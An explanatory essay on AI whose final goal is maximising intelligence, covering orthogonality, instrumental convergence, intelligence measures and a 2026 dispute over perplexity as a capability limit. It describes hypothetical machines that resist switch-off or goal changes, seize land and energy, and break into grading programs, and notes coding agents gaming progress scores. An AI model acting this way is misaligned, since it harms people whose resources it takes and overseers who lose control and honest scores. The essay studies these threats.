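# Maximising Intelligence as an AI's Final Goal, and the Argument That Almost Any Goal Favours Self-Improvement

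## The basic ideas of goals, intelligence and self-improvement

Researchers have written about machines that design better machines since at least the early 1960s. An artificial intelligence (AI) system could come to seek greater intelligence either as an end in itself or because intelligence would help it achieve some other goal. These two possibilities are easy to confuse, but they call for different arguments.

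Suppose engineers build two machines and instruct one to become as intelligent as possible and the other to compute as many digits of pi as it can. For a while, both may look for faster chips and rewrite the slow parts of their own programs. But the pi machine does this only because better hardware and software yield more digits. If someone offered it a warehouse of simple calculators that would produce digits faster than any redesign of its program, it would have good reason to take the calculators and drop the redesign. The other machine would not, because the calculators wouldn't make it more intelligent.

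### Final goals and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve something else. Greater intelligence is a final goal for one of the two machines and an instrumental goal for the other.

Some writers say "terminal" instead of "final", including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that people want delicious food for its own sake but manufacture plastic because it is useful. In their examples, an AI might want to calculate digits of pi, fill the universe with artificial diamond, or keep its own reward button pressed. Factories would serve all three goals, since they can make computers, diamonds, or walls and weapons to guard the button. They add that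 a well-functioning mind keeps an instrumental goal only as long as it is useful, which is why the pi machine abandons its redesign when the calculators arrive.

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, treats words like "want", when applied to machines, as metaphors that his argument could do without. A system that can follow a complicated course of action towards its objective will act as if it had goals, whatever goes on inside it. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, offers a rough behavioural test: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, then making ice cream is one of its goals. The test also shows that a short record of behaviour reveals little about an agent's goals, since someone who watched both machines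 buy chips for a month could not tell which one had digits as its goal.

### Intelligence as skill at reaching goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Most of the arguments about self-improvement rely on this sense, which leaves out the wisdom, curiosity and good judgement about what is worth doing that the word can suggest in ordinary use. Armstrong thinks "efficiency" would be the better word, because what matters is whether the agent achieves its goals across varied situations, not how it works internally.

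The usual formal model of this skill is expected utility. An agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the pi machine has one year left to run, and its utility is the number of digits it computes. If it works steadily, it is certain to compute 100 trillion digits. If it first redesigns its processor, it has a 60% chance of computing 300 trillion and a 40% chance of wrecking the processor and computing none. The redesign has an expected value of 0.6 × 300 = 180 trillion digits, so the machine chooses it. If the chance of success were less than one in three, steady work would have the higher expected value.

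The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and identifies four major challenges to it. One concerns infinite or unbounded value, which is relevant here because neither of the two machines has a goal with an obvious limit.

Self-improvement is capability gain that an agent brings about in itself or in a successor it builds. Capability gain includes anything that lets the agent achieve more, such as better reasoning, extra computing power, new tools and new knowledge, so it is broader than intelligence. In *The Singularity* (2010), for example, the philosopher David Chalmers does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. The distinction does not affect the pi machine, which produces more digits at twice the speed either way, but it determines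 whether a faster chip counts as progress for the machine whose goal is intelligence. Self-improvement is recursive when each gain helps produce the next.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence, in the sense of skill at reaching goals, could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis and describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate the decimals of pi.

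Bostrom attaches several caveats to the orthogonality thesis. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold complicated goals or the processing power to connect them to its decisions. An intelligent mind that can alter itself might not stay intelligent for long if it has "an urgent desire to be stupid". The thesis also concerns only what is logically possible, so engineers might still find it hard to give a superintelligent machine whatever goal they chose, even if they knew how to make it intelligent.

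Bostrom also separates intelligence from the richer notion that some philosophers call rationality. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man always prefers great suffering on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still predict and plan without fault, which would make him highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

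The oldest objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and want to do it. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, this objection fails. Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could still hold if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override the moral belief. High intelligence might not lead an agent to acquire the motivating belief. Or someone might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponded to beliefs and desires.

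Two years earlier, Chalmers had described the same dispute as one between Hume and Immanuel Kant, who held that some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, then growing intelligence might also bring a "morality explosion". Designers would also find it harder to set the values of later systems, which might reject their predecessors' values as irrational. Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. The Kantian argument assumes both that rationality leads to good values and that intelligence leads to rationality. Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, which puts the second assumption in doubt and accounts for part of the strength of his thesis.

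Armstrong argues for the thesis more directly, by pointing out that anyone who denies it must believe there is some goal G that no efficient real-world system could have. A human society would have to fail to build a system with goal G even if it had strong reasons to build one, a million years and vast resources. Every evolutionary process and every kind of training would have to fail too. That position looks hard to defend, but the argument shows only that efficient systems with such goals could exist. Real developers will use particular methods and aim at a narrow range of goals, and Armstrong himself says that the thesis serves them mainly as a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

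Armstrong also concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient could not remain highly intelligent, nor could one that wanted to impress people who wished it to be less efficient. He therefore restricts his version to goals that make no intrinsic reference to the agent's intelligence. This excludes a machine whose engineers told it to become as intelligent as possible, but the exclusion is not evidence against such a machine. The troublesome agents are unstable because achieving their goal destroys their intelligence, whereas an agent that wants more intelligence has a reason to preserve and increase it.

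Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. His examples include preserving themselves, acquiring resources and, most relevant here, improving their own intelligence.

### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched a route to machines that design better machines. He thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, it would take mainly money to reach the level of a baby, and then of "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow and guessed that it would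 come in 1978. He answered doubts that a machine could have motives by saying that homing missiles already behave as if they had them.

Three years later, Good (1965) gave the idea its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He wrote that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. He argued that a machine that outdid any human at every intellectual task could also design better machines than humans could, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine, he said, would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers leaves out that condition when he quotes the sentence, but the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge includes it in *Technological Singularity*.

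In Good's account, people ask the machine for a better design, but the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that nobody would need to ask. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including a drive to improve themselves. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a lecture that March, later published as a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he explained that a change to a system's own software or hardware affects its whole future, so a system that makes its algorithms more efficient performs better "forever". His running example was a chess-playing robot. It has no interest in intelligence as such, but it has reason to write a better search algorithm because that would help it to play.

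Bostrom's 2012 paper adopted the underlying idea, with credit to Omohundro, but dropped the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower may occasionally resist. Bostrom observes that most people file their tax returns, and that filing them averts trouble that would get in the way of many other aims, yet nobody would say that humans have a drive to fill out tax forms. He wanted a claim about reasons instead, and pairing it with the orthogonality thesis let him predict something about a machine whose final goal nobody knows.

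### Three questions that are easy to confuse

This history contains three separate questions, although it can read as one continuous argument that ends in an intelligence explosion. The first is whether greater intelligence would help an agent reach its goals. The second is whether the agent would seek it. The third is whether the agent would succeed repeatedly, with each gain making the next one possible.

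Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence says that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates these claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad is writing about power, but the point also applies to intelligence. Even if greater intelligence would help an agent achieve one goal in its situation, whether the agent pursues it depends on everything else the agent cares about.

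Good raised a version of this problem in 1962, when he remarked that a "selfish" machine might not want to design a much better machine to replace itself. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Chalmers calls obstacles of this kind motivational defeaters. In these cases, a system could create a more intelligent successor but does not, either because its designers made it reluctant or because it works out that a successor is not in its interests. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion.

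An agent that seeks greater intelligence may still not gain much of it. In a separate paper on the singularity hypothesis, Thorstad treats the claim that machine intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate as ambitious and in need of its own defence. Chalmers describes a case in which growth peters out because a 10% increase in intelligence allows only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation is more intelligent than the last, but if the gains keep halving, the total improvement over all generations is only about 21%. Chalmers doubts that returns would fall like this, since small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they build.

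The first machine's only goal is to be as intelligent as possible, so the question of whether greater intelligence would help it hardly arises. It also has no competing aims to hold it back, so the main open question is whether its efforts would work. Chalmers notes that a single system that greatly valued creating more intelligent systems might be enough to overcome the reluctance of other systems if it came first. If it came later, the others might keep it in check. For the pi machine, all three questions are open, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next.

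## What it would mean to maximise intelligence

An intelligence maximiser is a hypothetical agent whose only final goal is to increase intelligence under some stated measure. Most of the difficulty lies in specifying that measure. The pi machine can count its digits, but a machine told to become as intelligent as possible has no goal until someone decides what "intelligence" refers to.

The engineers must decide whether to count the machine's own intelligence, that of the successors it builds, or everyone's, including people's. They must also choose how to measure intelligence and how to combine the measurements. The goal could be to maximise the highest level that any single system reaches or the total across all systems, either at one moment or over the whole future.

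### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition meant to cover machines as well as people. The idea is to try an agent out in every environment that a computer could simulate, from a coin-guessing game to a stock market. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the rewards over a whole run add up to something between 0 and 1. The agent's universal intelligence is then

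Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so success in simple worlds counts for more.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist scores 0.8 in the simplest and 0.4 in the other two, for a weighted total of 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.55. A generalist scores 0.6 in the simplest and 0.8 in the other two, for a total of 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60. The generalist is more intelligent by this measure, even though it does worse in the most heavily weighted environment.

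Legg and Hutter defend the weights with Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this defence. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and it is not obvious why it should also determine how much success in a simple world adds to an agent's intelligence.

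The weights also depend on the programming language in which the shortest program is written, or technically on the reference machine that runs it, and this choice has nothing to do with the agent. Changing the reference machine alters each program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Theorists can often ignore such a constant, but here each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If a new language left the simplest environment at 1 bit and lengthened the other two to 3 and 4 bits, the specialist would score 0.475 and the generalist 0.45, reversing their order. A language could even have a one-bit program for chess, which would give chess at least half of the total weight. An intelligence maximiser that could choose its own reference machine could therefore raise its score without learning anything, by choosing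 a language that has short programs for whatever it already does well.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that simulates an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program, and for some of those you could never determine whether they will stop running. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that a computer can get closer to the true value by running longer but cannot, in general, determine how close it is.

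A machine with universal intelligence as its final goal would be maximising a measure that has an upper limit. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1 (or above 0.875 in the toy case). Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, from which the definition grew, achieves the highest possible score, but it needs more computation than any physical machine could supply. A real machine could keep approaching the limit, though the total left to gain would be finite. The world the machine lives in also contributes only one term to an infinite sum. The machine would therefore be trying to become an agent that would do well across a vast range of mostly imaginary worlds, and its actions in the real one would matter only as a means to that.

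### Quantities that physics can define

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) asks which goals would keep their meaning as an AI came to understand the world better. He imagines an AI with the goal of maximising the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks a goal based on "meaningfulness" might fail in the same way. Only goals expressed in physical quantities seem to him certain to stay well defined, and he lists five quantities that one could probably define in terms of how particles are arranged. Two of them, the share of all matter in the form of some chosen organism and the amount of consciousness in the universe, have little to do with intelligence. The other three could serve as rough definitions of it.

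Causal entropy measures the variety of paths that a system's future could take within some period. Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer, who introduced the term, argue that it is the hallmark of intelligence, and Tegmark describes it as a stand-in for future opportunities. If a robot in a hallway is equally likely to go through any of eight doors, the entropy of its next move is 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In a cupboard with one exit, it is zero. A robot that maximised causal entropy would stay out of cupboards, keep its battery full and resist anyone who tried to lock it up. It would also be slow to commit, since going through one door may close off the other seven, and it would value eight worthless rooms as much as eight useful ones. Much of what it pursued would be freedom of movement rather than skill, just as a very intelligent person in prison has less causal entropy than a less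 intelligent person who is free to travel.

Another candidate on Tegmark's list is the AI's ability to predict the future, which he links to AIXI. An agent that maximised this ability would build telescopes, run experiments and look for better theories. But if its score is the share of its predictions that come true, it could also raise the score by making its surroundings easier to predict. An agent that forecasts the weather correctly 70% of the time could spend years getting to 80%, or it could seal itself in a dark room, predict that nothing will happen and reach 100%. A powerful agent could achieve the same by making the rest of the world as uneventful as the room. To avoid this, the score has to measure how well the agent would predict across many possible worlds, which brings back the problem of how to weight them.

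An agent that maximised the computing capacity of the universe would turn as much matter as it could into computers. What they calculated, or whether anyone switched them on, would make no difference to its goal, because a computer has the same capacity when it is off. The agent's own intelligence would be only an instrumental goal, as it is for the pi machine, even though the agent would appear devoted to thought.

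Tegmark doubts that any of the five would be a desirable final goal, because humans are not the best solution to any of them.

### Own ability, total intelligence and a test score

Suppose a machine has an ability of 100 on some agreed scale and scores 70% on a standard test of ability. It can use a data centre for one year in one of three ways.

| Use of the data centre | Machine's own ability | Added to the world's total | Test score |
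|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain itself | 130 | 30 | 78% |
| Build and run fifty weaker systems, each with an ability of 60 | 100 | 3,000 | 70% |
| Break into the grading program | 100 | 0 | 100% |

A machine whose goal is its own peak ability retrains itself. One whose goal is the total intelligence in the world builds fifty weaker systems, and one whose goal is a test score breaks into the grading program. Each would be maximising intelligence under the measure its engineers gave it.

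Engineers who give a machine the goal of peak ability must specify whether it is still the same agent if retraining replaces nearly everything in it or the improved version runs on different hardware. Without such a rule, the machine might have no reason to build a successor far more capable than itself, which is the reluctance Good foresaw in a selfish machine. The engineers must also specify how time counts. If only the highest level ever reached matters, a machine could reach 130 for a day and burn out, having lost nothing by its own standard. If each year's level is added to a total, ten years at 110 are worth 1,100, and one year at 130 is worth only 130.

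Maximising the world's total intelligence raises a different problem, because intelligence may not add up. One system with an ability of 130 might solve a problem that fifty systems with an ability of 60 could not solve together. And if a pocket calculator counts for even a thousandth of a point, a trillion calculators would add a billion points to the total, which could outweigh all the scientists on Earth.

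Both difficulties raise the underlying question of whether intelligence is a quantity at all. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has justified the assumption that it is. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of school marks, where someone who scores 6 out of 10 in maths is not 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4. Chess-style ratings have a real unit, since they convert into chances of winning, but the unit measures only success against other players. If a player's chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, their rating rises by the same amount each time, but nothing shows that their ability does too.

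Two scales that rank every system in the same order could still make an intelligence maximiser behave differently. This is because calculating expected utility means multiplying each outcome's score by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a machine that scores 100 could try a risky redesign with equal chances of leaving it at 80 or 130. The average is 105, so it goes ahead. If a second scale changes 80 to 60 and 130 to 135 but keeps 100 the same, the average is 97.5, so the machine leaves itself alone.

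Test scores at least supply a definite number. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence by them in 1923, in a line that Brock quotes: "Intelligence is what the tests test." That may be a reasonable starting point for studying schoolchildren, but a machine whose final goal is a high score has a reason to tamper with the test, because a false 100% meets the goal as well as a real one. Self-improving coding agents have already gamed the scores meant to track their progress.

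Even an honest test can measure improvement only up to a point. On MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. An agent that had answered every sound question correctly could raise its score further only by learning the examiners' mistakes.

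### An agent's goal, a developer's wish and a training reward

AI companies want more intelligent models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in the company's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). But a company's models need not share its aims. A model may be speeding up another model's training code because an engineer assigned the task, and it would work on a tax program instead if someone asked.

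Developers reward models for ability during training, but this doesn't necessarily make the models value ability. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as maths problems, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The reward only selects behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour on the training tasks. The model might come to care about solving maths problems or about satisfying graders, or it might acquire a loose collection of habits. If it came to value the reward itself, like the AI that guards its own reward button, it would value ability only as a means to reward.

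Tegmark gives an example from evolution. Natural selection favoured humans for passing on their genes, but humans acquired a "hodgepodge" of preferences that used to serve that end, such as a desire for sex and a taste for sweet food. People who understand this still use contraceptives and drink diet sodas. Strong selection for ability could likewise produce a very capable system with no particular desire to become more capable. The analogy shows that a system's goal can differ from what it was rewarded for, but only observation can establish how often this happens in trained models.

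### The dispute over perplexity

Developers have their own reasons for wanting a single measure of intelligence. In November 2026, researchers were alarmed by signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and several companies were discussing how to slow progress together. OpenAI put forward a single measure on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity (Pachocki, 2026).

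Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of the text, and the less probable the piece that comes next, the higher the surprise, which is measured in bits. If three successive pieces had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprises would be 1, 2 and 3 bits, with an average of 2 bits. The perplexity is 2 to the power of that average, or 4, meaning that the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the average surprise, called log-perplexity or loss, and a lower figure is better.

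Pachocki bases his case on the view that most modern AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that arises when developers train a program to predict, or equivalently to compress, an enormous body of data. This is close to the predictive power on Tegmark's list. It improves on that measure because developers test the model on a fixed file that was not in its training data, so the model cannot raise its score by making the world more predictable.

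OpenAI published log-perplexity figures with the proposal. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), they were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

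A week later Altman and Brockman built on the idea in an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The essay calls perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". It does not propose a level for the first limit or name anyone who would check compliance. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, reads it as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

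Anthropic's reply came on 4 December from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool". He objected that it describes a model only after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, and misses whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with each model's loss beside its score on a broad index of capabilities:

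| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but comes third on the index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds a similar pattern over a longer period in OpenAI's published data, with little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Loss alone therefore doesn't capture most of what OpenAI achieved in those years.

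The loss figures are also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz notes that they depend on the training data and how a model splits text into pieces. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI tests on a sample of its own code, while Anthropic uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

The table's other measure, the index, is no more solid. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version of this index combines results from many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tests on a common scale of difficulty, so it can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. But as with IQ, the scale comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 need not represent the same increase in ability as 22 points elsewhere.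 The table does show that two serious measures of capability can rank the same models differently.

According to oaoage, Kaplan also warns that companies could shift the number by changing how they train or test a model, and that a cap on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to gain ability. A company under a limit has a reason to make its model more able without raising its score. This is the reverse of the test-score problem, in which a machine whose goal is a high score has a reason to raise it without becoming more able.

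Kaplan would track several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This could work well for a safety limit, because a worrying result on any one measure can be enough to raise an alarm. But the measures alone would not define a goal for an intelligence maximiser. If two designs each did better on a different measure, the machine could not choose between them until someone had decided how to weigh the measures against each other.

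## Why a machine that maximised intelligence would be dangerous

Suppose the engineers choose a measure of intelligence, such as the total in the world or the highest ability that any one system reaches, and build a machine that is very good at maximising it. The argument for danger is that the machine could harm people even though neither goal is hostile to them, because it would have a use for the resources they need to survive.

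The argument has four premises:

1. The goal is unbounded, so however much intelligence exists, the machine would prefer more.
2. More matter, energy and computing power would help it produce more intelligence.
3. Nothing in the goal counts human interests.
4. The machine is able to take what it needs, even if people try to stop it.

If all four hold, the machine has reason to take land, power and materials that people need, and to prevent anyone from switching it off or changing its goal. Suppose a valley grows food for a million people, and covering it with solar panels and computers would add 5 points to the machine's score. The score gives no weight to the people, so the machine covers the valley unless doing so would lose it more than 5 points elsewhere.

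Bostrom reaches the same conclusion about a machine that computes pi. He notes that people might threaten such a machine and are made of matter it could use. The machine cooperates with them as long as cooperation yields more digits. If it comes to expect more digits from a world without people, it stops cooperating at once.

### Physical limits and diminishing returns

The first premise fails for some measures. No agent can score above 1 on universal intelligence, so a machine close to that limit has almost nothing left to gain. Physics may also limit the ability of any single system. Light takes about 43 milliseconds to travel the length of the Earth's diameter, and in that time a processor running at a billion steps a second completes 43 million steps. A mind the size of a planet would spend much of its time waiting for its own signals, so a machine maximising its peak ability might stay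 compact. This reason for staying small doesn't apply to a machine maximising the total intelligence of many separate systems.

Even that machine would eventually run out of material. Bostrom describes a sphere of infrastructure spreading from the home planet until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts everything else out of reach. The goal therefore has a limit in practice, but that limit is too far away to protect anyone on Earth.

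Diminishing returns would not necessarily stop a machine that maximised intelligence from acquiring more computing power. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds just one point of ability. A machine that starts with one data centre needs one more for the first doubling and about half a million more for the twentieth. A company would stop long before that, because it has other uses for its money. The machine has no other use for anything, so it would continue unless obtaining the extra data centres reduced its ability by more than the one point they added. Bostrom expects resources in space to become much easier to obtain once someone can build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that make copies of themselves from whatever material they find. After the first successful launch, further expansion would use almost none of the builder's own resources. Even a superintelligence that cared only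 about its home planet would then have reason to harvest resources elsewhere, since it could use them to plan for that planet and defend it.

Impatience would not stop the expansion either. Suppose a machine values everything half as much for each year it has to wait, and that launching a probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings back 3 units a year later. If it launches today, it uses 1 unit for a return it values at 1.5. If it plans a launch in ten years, it now values the resources used at about 0.001 and the return at about 0.0015. Both figures have shrunk by the same factor, so the return is still worth 1.5 times the resources used.

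All this assumes that the machine can expand easily. Bostrom accepts that expansion might not be worthwhile for an agent without the necessary technology, and that a latecomer might find that rivals had already taken everything. He also admits that nobody fully understands how a superintelligence would behave if it suspected that others like it existed. The second premise is therefore more secure for a powerful machine with no rivals than for an early machine that has to buy its electricity. But the early machine would also be confined to the Earth, where the nearest resources are those that people already use.

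### A goal with a cap

Engineers might try to make the goal safe by capping it, for example by asking the machine to reach an ability of 130 and giving it no credit for going higher. Bostrom's example of a capped goal is "to make 32 paperclips". After making the paperclips, an agent with this goal has to allow for the chance that it has miscounted or that one of them doesn't meet the specification, so it checks them and corrects any fault. Each further check makes success slightly more certain. The gain shrinks each time, but checking is still worth more than doing nothing, and the agent has nothing else to do. It could go on acquiring resources indefinitely to run more checks.

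The same could happen with a target of 130. Suppose success is worth 1 point, and that one test leaves a 1% chance that the machine has fallen short, two tests leave 0.01% and three leave 0.0001%. The second test adds 0.0099 points to the machine's expected score, and the third adds 0.000099. If there is no penalty for testing, the machine runs both and keeps testing. If its engineers deduct 0.001 points per test, it runs the second and skips the third.

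The machine keeps checking endlessly only if, as Bostrom himself states, using extra resources has no relevant downside for it. A small penalty is enough to end the checking, and so is a design that stops once it is 99% sure it has reached 130, instead of maximising expected utility. But neither change restricts how the machine gets to 130. If the quickest way is to retrain itself in a stolen data centre, the cap does not rule that out. The penalty also has to apply to the right thing, since a penalty for each test does nothing to discourage one enormous test.

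### Several goals and firm constraints

The third premise can hold even if the measure includes people's own intelligence. If each of 8 billion people has an ability of 100, humanity contributes 800 billion points to the world's total. But if the land and energy that sustain those people could run machines worth 8 trillion points, the machines would contribute ten times as much. Since the total would count people's intelligence but not their interests, the goal would favour using those resources for the machines.

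Tegmark concludes that because humans are not the best solution to any rigorously defined goal, a superintelligence with such a goal could do better by eliminating them. This goes slightly too far, because the effort of eliminating them might outweigh the gain. The claim becomes more plausible as the machine becomes more capable, since the effort shrinks.

Engineers could add human welfare as a second goal. A second goal can outweigh the benefits of an act that serves the first, as in Thorstad's example of the bank he would not rob, but whether it does here depends on how the goals are weighted. Suppose the welfare of everyone alive is worth at most 1,000 points, while intelligence has no upper limit. The machine leaves the Earth alone as long as converting it would yield only 900 points. When better technology raises the yield to 1,100, the machine converts it. If the machine adds the two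 goals together, a large enough gain in intelligence will always outweigh human welfare.

A firm constraint removes options before the machine compares their scores. If a rule forbids taking land that people live on, it doesn't matter whether the land would yield 1,100 points or a million. Such a constraint would defeat the argument if the engineers worded it well and the machine kept it, but both conditions are hard to meet. A rule might cover land but not sunlight, or the machine's own actions but not those of a successor it builds without the rule. An agent with an unbounded goal would always have a reason to look for such gaps.

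### Whether the machine could act on its reasons

The fourth premise concerns power. A machine that people can easily switch off might have the same reasons as a stronger one but be unable to act on them. It might even behave well because it is weak, so its good behaviour at that stage would be little evidence of what it would do later.

An intelligence maximiser also tends to make the fourth premise true as it progresses towards its goal, because each gain in planning ability makes it harder to outwit. But intelligence alone doesn't supply chips, electricity or network access. People control all of these at first, so the premise depends partly on what they choose to connect the machine to.

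### Comparison with a paperclip maximiser

The best-known example of a dangerous machine is one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Like a machine that maximises intelligence, it would try to become more intelligent for a while. But only paperclips count towards its goal, so at some point it has to switch from improving itself to making them. When it switches depends on how many more paperclips a further improvement would let it make.

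Yudkowsky and Soares describe a switch of this kind in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, another part of the supplement to their book. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat cheesecake, the tastier the better. It might use up a whole galaxy in its first million years, trying every plausible recipe. Once it could barely improve the recipe any further, it would turn all the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat it until the end of time.

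An intelligence maximiser might change its methods, but it would never have to stop improving intelligence in order to produce something else. The machinery it builds to think with is already part of its goal, at least if that goal includes its own ability. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, might stop improving itself early if its factories already worked well, which could give people some relief because they would face an opponent whose ability had levelled off. Otherwise, the two machines pose much the same threat, because both can use the same matter and energy.

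### Whether a more intelligent mind would correct its goal

The oldest objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent machine might see that its goal was bad and choose a better one. That objection applies here too.

Yudkowsky, who now warns against building superintelligence, used to believe something like this. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls deciding in 1996 to spend his life creating the intelligence explosion. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought they were refusing to admit how much intelligence matters. He reasoned that he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and that nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

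By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, every outcome has a utility of zero, so that possibility makes no difference to any decision. Even a 70% chance that nothing matters adds 0.7 × 0 = 0 to the value of every option, and only the other 30% can favour one option over another. If something is right, humans have failed for centuries to agree on what it is, but a superintelligence could find out. He concluded that building one must be right if anything is. He answered the objection that it might wipe out humanity by saying that either this would be the right thing to do or nothing was right, in which case building it could not be wrong.

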